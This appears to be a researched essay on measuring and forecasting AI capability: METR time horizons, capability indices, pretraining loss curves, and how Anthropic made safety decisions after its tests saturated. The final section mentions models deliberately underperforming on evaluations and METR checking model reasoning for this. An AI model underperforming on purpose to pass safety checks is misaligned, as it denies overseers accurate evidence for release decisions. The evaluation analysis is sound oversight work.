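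According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure weights tasks by human working time. It doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds at the tasks it tries to lead, so the share could be 26% whether Claude failed at half of them or almost none. The measure also relies partly on ratings generated by Claude. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less detail than OpenAI.

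The third objection, which is more serious, is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an idea work when the idea is wrong. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite, but a company's records will always contain some. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, an agent that completes all the others will have a success rate of only 80%.

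The table shows how much this could change OpenAI's October figures. It uses October's own slope, assumes the same share of tasks is impossible in both groups, and compares the results with the 5.4 hours that METR's measurement implies.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the rest | METR's figure divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 20 |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 13 |
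| 20% | 44 minutes | 7 |
| 30% | 77 minutes | 4 |

Nobody has published the true share, so the table shows only how sensitive an 80% horizon is to it. Classifier errors have a similar effect. If the classifier wrongly marked one success in ten as a failure, agents that never failed would appear to succeed 90% of the time. METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons because a few broken tasks would distort them, and in a company's records the same problem probably begins at much lower reliability.

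Impossible tasks can't explain all the failures. Agents succeeded on 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% were impossible. It would be surprising if three-quarters of the requests for serving code were impossible, so most of the failures there probably reflect what agents can't yet do unaided.

### Researchers hand over harder tasks

As agents improve, researchers may also give them work that nobody would have tried before, which would hold success rates down even as ability rises. Delegating can save time even when an agent is unreliable. If a task would take three hours by hand, and setting up and checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, delegating saves time on average whenever the agent succeeds more than one time in twelve, ignoring the cost of computing.

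OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents valuable despite the failures. In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade-off, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the best agents. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher running several agents at once can give one of them a task that it will probably fail.

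There is some evidence that people are asking for longer and higher-level tasks. OpenAI's September report describes such a shift. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that among individual users of Codex, the share who had asked for something that would take a person over eight hours grew fastest from December 2025 to May 2026, though from a low base. Longer tasks alone wouldn't lower the rates quoted here, because OpenAI reports them separately by length. Selection would matter only if tasks of the same length had become harder in other ways, such as through vaguer instructions.

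If that happened, the measured growth would understate the real growth. October's agents completed 46% of October's two-to-four-hour tasks. Suppose they would have completed 60% of March's. With the shared slope, that difference is worth about one more doubling, so the horizon would have grown eightfold in seven months instead of fourfold.

Selection can also raise the rates. In the September report, monitoring training runs was one of the categories that had grown most since January, and agents are good at it. Moving a tenth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the average success rate by about 5 points with no improvement in the agents. But 43% of all tasks would have had to switch to produce the whole 23-point rise from March to October. A shift that large within one group of tasks seems unlikely, so the agents almost certainly improved. OpenAI's figures don't show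 whether selection made the improvement look larger or smaller.

A company could find out by saving a sample of March's tasks, with the code and data from that time, and giving the same tasks to October's agents. This would turn the records back into a fixed benchmark, which models would eventually saturate. But the company could draw a new sample every few months and run the same agents on both the old and new samples to link the scores.

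Selection also affects what the records leave out. Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects people to give agents any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize. If he is right, agents could succeed on every task in OpenAI's records while people still limited the pace of research.

### How much of the gap is real

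A large part of the gap may arise because the two measures base task length on different people. METR's times are closer to a newcomer's, and contractors who tried problems from METR's own code took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers working on familiar code, a two-hour task in its records could take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, a range that includes METR's figure of 27 hours.

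The ratio comes from only five problems, and OpenAI's estimates may not assume that much familiarity. But a difference in familiarity could account for the whole gap at 50% success. At 80%, where Naam puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes, it would reduce the gap from a factor of 27 to a factor between 1.5 and 5. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, that might explain most or all of the rest.

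The gap still exists. Real work is messier than METR's tasks partly because it requires knowledge that nobody has written down, and a company that wants to replace its own staff's hours has to measure tasks by how long its staff would take. Naam is right that METR's chart is misleading for that purpose.

Naam's stronger claim, that METR's chart is wrong about how fast AI is improving, has much weaker support. METR's time horizons can be accurate for self-contained tasks even if horizons for in-house tasks are ten times shorter, and both can still double at the same rate. OpenAI's success rates from March and October are compatible with this.

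## Forecasting when the main measure runs out

Forecasters care more about how fast the horizon grows than about whether METR's hours match an employee's hours, because they extend the trend to predict what AI will be able to do in later years. That requires recent measurements, and by spring 2026 METR could no longer give precise ones. Some earlier forecasts ran to the end of that year, so METR's November results offer a rough check on them.

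### Predictions for the end of 2026

In late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee informally polled colleagues on how long the 50% horizon would be by the end of 2026. Twelve respondents gave an average 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. If their uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these answers imply a median forecast of about 22 hours.

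On 14 January, Cotra forecast the length of task that AI agents would fail half the time in December. The median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. Extrapolating the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure because growth might have sped up. On 5 March, after the results for Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. The new guess was over 100 hours, if METR could find a way to measure it.

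| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Central estimate | METR's 27 hours, divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff poll, late 2025 | about 22 hours (implied) | 1.2 |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours | 1.1 |
| Cotra, March | over 100 hours | less than 0.3 |

At face value, the January forecast was very good and the March revision was worse. With a slope of β = 0.6 in METR's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would fail about 48% of 24-hour tasks, which is close to what Cotra had ruled out.

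But the forecasts and the result are on different scales. The poll and Cotra's January forecast predate TH1.1, the March guess followed a TH1.1 result, and the 27 hours come from TH2's harder tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, and METR measured its horizon at 12 hours. If the horizon of new models doubled every 3.6 months throughout the year, as METR reported in November, three doublings from those 12 hours would bring it to about 96 hours by the end of December, almost exactly Cotra's March guess. Growth at the same rate from 27 hours would bring it to about 36 hours by then if the 27-hour model dates from mid-November, or 53 if it dates from mid-September.

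So Cotra may have been right in March about how fast agents would improve, and wrong mainly because TH1.1 overestimated Opus 4.6. The January forecast may have looked accurate partly because growth was faster than expected while the new suite gave lower readings, and the two errors cancelled out. The published results aren't enough to settle this. METR's staff had foreseen a difficulty like this, since the poll's respondents gave only about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable figure.

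Most of the disagreement between forecasts came from which past trend the forecaster chose to extend. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1. Thirteen months of growth at different rates lead to very different places:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 131 days (TH1.1, models since 2023) | 43 hours |
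| 3.5 months (recent models only) | 70 hours |

*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, gave the shortest doubling time, based on its reading of METR's updated figures as roughly tenfold growth a year. This estimate was also the closest to the 3.6 months that METR found in November. A forecaster who used it would have predicted the growth rate almost perfectly but still overestimated the published horizon by a wide margin.

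### Fitting a trend to the models that remain

METR considers TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so anyone fitting a trend has to decide how to treat models that measure above that. The simplest choice is to leave them out. This removes the least trustworthy measurements, but it also biases the trend downward, because a model near the cutoff is more likely to stay in the fit if its measurement happens to come out low.

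Suppose the true horizon has grown from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, doubling every four months. METR then tests two equally able models and, by chance, measures one at 10 hours and the other at 25. Their geometric mean is about 16 hours, which matches the trend. If the analyst drops the model measured above 16 hours, only the low estimate remains. A line from 1 hour to 10 over the same 16 months gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, which is 20% too long.

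The bias is smaller when the fit includes many earlier models, because one or two models at the end of a three-year series don't move the line much, whether an analyst keeps them or not. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, used METR's horizons and found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. That is almost identical to METR's January figure of 131 days, although METR published results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview between the two estimates.

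The rule becomes a bigger problem once every new leading model is above the limit, because the fit then stops changing. The estimated doubling time would stay at 129 days, with the same confidence interval, even if progress stalled or doubled in speed. Malo and colleagues describe their projections as extrapolation, and more of the curve is extrapolated with each release.

An analyst can do better by treating such a model as censored, which means recording only that its horizon is at least 16 hours. The fit then favours curves that put the model above 16 hours, regardless of how far above. This avoids discarding the lucky models, and it is how medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a study ends. But it can't recover the missing information, so a line that puts Mythos Preview at 20 hours satisfies the condition about as well as one that puts it at 200. Keeping METR's point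 estimates would give a definite answer, but it would probably be too high if TH1.1 exaggerated horizons near its limit.

### Exponential or faster

The missing information matters most to forecasters who think growth is faster than exponential. In the usual version of this idea, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes *D* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the one before, then *n* doublings take

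T(*n*) = *D* × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.9, the total time never exceeds 10 × *D*, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table compares this with steady growth. Both curves start at one hour and reach 16 hours after 16 months, so the first doubling on the accelerating curve must take 4.65 months.

| Months | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
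|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 118 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | about 2,100 hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | about 400,000 hours |

During the first 16 months, the curves never differ by more than about 16%. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, the most precise it had for a leading model at the time, ran from about half the estimate to more than twice it, so no fit to such data could distinguish the curves. They separate clearly only above 16 hours, where TH1.1 could provide little more than a lower bound.

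Harder tasks help, but if TH2 gives lower readings than TH1.1 for the same ability, joining the two series could make faster-than-exponential growth look exponential.

Time horizons may also grow faster than exponentially even if models don't improve that fast. Cotra argues that very long tasks can usually be split into shorter ones. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it. But a month-long project usually benefits from being divided into parts with written plans and handovers, and a project of several years is always divided this way. If this were true in the extreme, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could also make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the parts. Its time horizon would then jump from weeks to years with little improvement in the agent.

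Cotra doubts that it would fully work, since splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without a wider view of it might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient, and could keep far more thorough records than human teams do. Cotra also passes on a suggestion from Tom Cunningham of METR to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need. As projects get bigger, that should grow much more slowly than one person's working time, and it might be a better guide to difficulty.

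Forecasts of automation depend heavily on how fast horizons grow beyond the measured range. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extends the 80% horizon to between about 3 and 125 years, according to Lewis (2026), in *General capability*. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 5.4 hours. The table uses a working year of 2,000 hours and shows how long the 80% horizon would take to grow from 5.4 hours to that range under different assumptions.

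| 80% horizon to reach | Doublings needed | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling | 3.6 months, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 10.1 | 5.9 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 125 working years | 15.5 | 9.0 years | 4.6 years | 2.4 years |

If the horizon keeps doubling every 7 months, the choice of target changes the forecast date by three years. If doublings keep getting quicker, the choice changes the date by about five months, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. That assumption has to hold for 10 to 15 doublings, but the 50% horizon has doubled fewer than five times since early 2025.

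A simpler model gives a later date than the faster curves. In a February note for METR, Thomas Kwa cut the AI Futures Project's model down to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumption produces the result. The note came out ten days before METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, so it does not include that estimate or any later measurements.

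### One score from many benchmarks

Instead of waiting for longer tasks, a forecaster can use a capability index, which combines tests that already exist into one score per model. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assumes that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

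Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is its discrimination, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual scores.

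The index can rank models that no single benchmark separates, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. Suppose every α is 1 and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 3. It scores 5% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 6. The latest model scores 95% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is about 9. The newer model's scores on both benchmarks put the old and latest models on the same scale, even though the easy benchmark is too easy to measure the latest model and the hard one is too hard to measure the old model.

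The index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in Epoch's data, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

The index can still run out, because a model that scored 100% on the hardest benchmark would have no finite capability estimate, for the same reason that a model passing every METR task has no finite time horizon estimate. Lewis points out that the two formulas are similar. METR's uses the logarithm of the time horizon where the index uses capability, and the logarithm of human time where the index uses difficulty. An index lasts longer mainly because anyone's new benchmark can extend it, and most benchmarks are much cheaper to build than a set of timed 100-hour tasks.

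Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Individual scores look precise. For example, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147, with a 90% interval from about 145 to 149.

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method to make its own index, AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable. METR also has an index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used alongside time horizons in November.

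Forecasters have used such scores to predict METR's results before METR publishes them. In February, one forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch's data and related the resulting scores to the horizons of eight recent models. The first version predicted a longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.3 Codex. Adding results from the newly released Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks enough to reverse that order. Many of the benchmark scores were ones that developers had chosen to publish, and they may have chosen flattering ones.

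The choice of models can also change the trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a graph of AECI scores from METR's November assessment of Anthropic, using different sets of models. One good fit had a jump when the first Mythos model arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, whereas METR had estimated that progress was about twice as fast. The two readings may give similar forecasts for one year ahead, but they diverge over longer periods because a steeper slope adds more every year and a jump adds to scores only once.

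Looking at companies separately makes the cause of the speedup less clear. After METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI trends each roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI, rather than of coding agents speeding up research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a company can adopt a new training method only once, while agents that speed up research should keep speeding it up as they improve. The data in the comment are sparse, and ECI scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

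### How much a point is worth

All these arguments about slopes depend on a point, or a doubling, representing the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. To say that AI is accelerating, we need an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is such a scale, because a rise of one degree means the same at 10° as at 50°. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI, and that existing measures can reliably show only which of two models is better.

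ECI's units come from the logistic function σ. Under it, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve changes the broad picture much, since ECI scores and simple rankings correlate at about 0.97. The zero and the size of a point are also conventions, which is why Epoch could once score GPT-5 at 2.7 and now score it at 150.

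A more serious problem is that people build benchmarks to separate the models of their own time. If new benchmarks distinguish models more finely than old ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. Item response theory can correct for this, but only if every benchmark's scores follow a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts. In Epoch's data, benchmarks released from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, or about twice without a statistical penalty that pulls the values together. Most of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, all strengths of reasoning models.

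Lewis suspects that METR's chart has a similar flaw. About a quarter of its tasks are single steps that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks made up of many steps. If a model's reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single steps rises by 5 percentage points, while its score on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 36%. Scores would therefore climb faster once models moved from the single steps to the longer tasks, even if their reliability improved at a constant pace. Lewis places the bend in METR's scores near that point, in 2024. ECI and METR's horizons might both show an acceleration in 2024 because they started using harder reasoning tests then.

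WeirdML's lack of acceleration fits this account because WeirdML is a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's tight limits. Giving models from before and after 2024 the same broad set of old and new tests could distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a join among tasks that take seconds or minutes can't explain why METR's doubling time fell again, to 3.6 months, in 2026, because the leading models had long since passed those tasks. The join between TH1.1 and TH2 might affect that figure.

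Lewis also objects to treating hours as the natural unit of ability. METR's horizon estimate rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But the time a person needs for a task grows roughly exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady gains in ability would be enough to produce exponential growth in the horizon. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks a model completes.

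This is a strong objection to calling progress "exponential" or "accelerating" without stating the units, but a much weaker objection to forecasts of particular results. Someone who wants to know when agents will complete half of all month-long software projects can extend METR's chart without believing that each doubling is an equal gain, as long as the past pattern continues. The flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted is a practical compromise, but it still depends on the logistic function and works only for task lengths that both people and models have attempted.

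### Predicting text instead of completing tasks

Pretraining loss avoids tasks altogether. During pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. To measure how well it has learned, developers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": given the first three words, how likely did the model think "chocolate" was? The loss is the average, over all *N* tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities:

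L = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*ᵢ)

This is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because nobody's text is fully predictable, and the lowest possible loss is unknown. Still, there is no hardest task to solve, and every token gives a little information about models at any level of capability.

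On 22 November, OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, gives the losses as 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. At these losses, the models typically assign the correct token a probability of about 40%, 47% and 48%, respectively.

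Most of that improvement came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take six and a half years at the old rate and 11 months at the new one. The speedup depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of about 4 to 10 times.

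A forecaster has to decide whether the new rate will last, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a reason to think it won't. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a model nicknamed Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together at once. Spud arrived in about March 2026, right when the trend bent. If OpenAI was catching up, averaging over the whole period gives a fairer idea of its pace. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.143, or 0.057 a year, which is about a third of the recent rate.

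The curve may also have technical flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord worried its shape was an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the curve would understate the progress made before GPT-4o, making the old trend look too flat and the recent one steeper by comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape, and the fall during 2026 is much too large to be explained by a change made in 2024.

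Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve somewhat supports gw because it bends much less than OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. Counting the unreleased model, loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier pace, while OpenAI's pace rose about sevenfold. Anthropic's figure probably overstates the change because it compares an unreleased model with released ones. The two companies used different text, so their losses are not comparable, but each company's change in pace is informative. METR also judged that Anthropic's loss seemed to fall faster in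 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then.

### A break that the indices don't show

If lower loss made models proportionally more capable, OpenAI's loss should have raised the capability indices ECI and MCI from early 2026. Neither index shows a matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR note of 5 December.

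In the note, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those they produce when reasoning before they answer. A model can get better at this while its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from lower loss in 2026. ECI and MCI let models use tokens flexibly, so both kinds of progress raise scores, which could rise steadily even as the source of progress changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

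OpenAI's older models show the first half of this pattern. Kaplan used them, together with AECI scores, to argue that loss misses much of what makes models capable. The figures are from 机器之心:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mostly because reinforcement learning taught the later models to reason at length. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking these models by loss would get the order badly wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

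Loss can still be useful for forecasting despite the counterexample. GPT-4.5 went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, which is also not a reasoning model, and scores 10 points higher, as one would expect if loss matters when the later training is similar. But a forecaster who sees only a company's loss curve can't tell how much reinforcement learning will follow. This is also the first difficulty Kaplan raises with using loss to set limits on development.

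Researchers could check METR's hypothesis with tests that stop models from writing out their reasoning, which removes most of the benefit of extra tokens. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's models should have improved unusually fast on those tests in 2026. OpenAI has found that its models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Stronger evidence would be a bend in the test scores on the same date and of about the same size as the bend in the loss. Researchers would also need harder tests of this kind, because GPT-6 Astra has nearly saturated several of the existing ones.

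Loss can also give early warning, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which it released later. Their AECI scores were 175.8 and 179.4, a difference of about six weeks of progress at the rate of about 29 points a year that dprkay read from METR's graph.

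## Safety decisions when tests no longer show inability

A forecaster can publish a wide range and wait, but a developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it and how closely to guard it. Developers have often based this decision on an inability argument:

1. The developer's safety policy names a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, that would require stronger safeguards.
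2. Evaluators choose proxy tasks that any model with that ability should be able to do.
3. The model fails those tasks, despite good tools, plenty of computing and no sign of holding back.
4. The developer concludes that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

Evaluators use proxies because testing the ability itself is usually too slow, costly or risky. To find out directly whether a model could do a researcher's job, a company would have to give it the job for months.

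Evaluators test models on tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones, so a model that fails the test probably can't do the dangerous task either. Once models saturate the test, evaluators can no longer use failure to rule out danger. But a pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the real task is harder. Most people who can run a mile, for example, can't run a marathon.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the proxy test 95% of the time. How much they learn from the result depends on how often models without the ability pass too.

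| Pass rate of models without the ability | Chance of the ability after a failure | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 90% | 5% | 10.5% |

When 90% of harmless models pass, a pass leaves the evaluators almost exactly where they started.

Even a failed test was never enough by itself to show inability, since a model might underperform on purpose or lack the right tools. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Evaluators therefore already relied on developers for part of the argument before the tests saturated.

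### Claude Opus 4.6 reaches the limit of Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of ability. In February 2026, one of its thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that crossed it would need more than ASL-3, the AI Safety Level under which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

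Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out the next safety level, ASL-4. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company wrote that the model had roughly reached those scores. The tests included hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's own research tasks, such as training a language model and writing a compiler. In one task, Opus 4.6 made a program 427 times faster using an experimental scaffold. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

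gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". The model had saturated Anthropic's cyber tests as well, as Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, noted.

Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It argued that an entry-level researcher needs to work reliably over long periods, so a model could do most of the job's short tasks and still be unable to do the job. This argument is reasonable, and METR's finding that models do worse on messier work supports it. But it implies that the proxies were too easy, and Anthropic had no harder ones and relied mainly on employees' impressions of the model and a survey of 16 of them.

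### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey respondents believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with tools likely to exist soon. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail and finds that it provides little evidence about the risk.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so everyone could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

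Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, but had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, it would not have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. The corrections could therefore only make the model look less capable.

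One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) pointed this out in the original version of its review and expected the company to correct it. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule ASL-4 in or out, which might have influenced their answers.

Employees may also be poor judges of how useful AI is. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. This shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. But the trial used early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff misjudged Opus 4.6.

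Anthropic responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that evaluators already rely on expert judgment for other risks. For example, they ask specialists to attack a model's safeguards or measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task. But those specialists observe particular attempts, whereas the survey asked employees to predict how a model would perform in a job it had never done. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. An internal team criticizes each capability assessment, but the company's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision.

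Mowshowitz called the use of a staff survey alarming and wrote that the system for such decisions had broken down. He still thought that releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 was right and that other developers' systems were worse. METR similarly agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but mostly for reasons outside Anthropic's report. It had its own test results, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

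Such a record of safe use can't help with the original release decision, because it accumulates only afterward. METR published its review on 8 May, three months after Opus 4.6 came out.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

METR also objected to the question Anthropic was asking. If an AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction, it would not have fully automated a researcher's job. But it could still greatly speed up AI progress and cause much of the same danger.

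In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy, which relies less on simple yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under this version, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's tests of the model. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models and must explain how any significantly more capable model affects the previous report. It concluded that catastrophic risk was still low with Mythos Preview, but this again took judgment because the model had saturated many of the tests.

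Anthropic can argue that a less capable model is safe by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concludes that the model is no more advanced than the company's most capable one. If the stronger model is safe enough to use, there is good reason to expect that the weaker one is too. But the comparison can't establish that the stronger model was safe, and any mistake in assessing that model carries over to every model judged against it. The comparison also requires a test that can still rank the two models.

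By August, Anthropic was stating in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

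A speedup matches METR's concern better than a job title does, and models can't max it out as they can a benchmark, but it is much harder to measure. One approach is to check whether a capability index has started rising faster. Mowshowitz cites estimates of about 1.7 times the earlier pace in the system card for a Claude Haiku model and at least 1.5 times in the one for Opus 5.5. But if the best models reach the top of the benchmarks behind the index, it will understate the acceleration.

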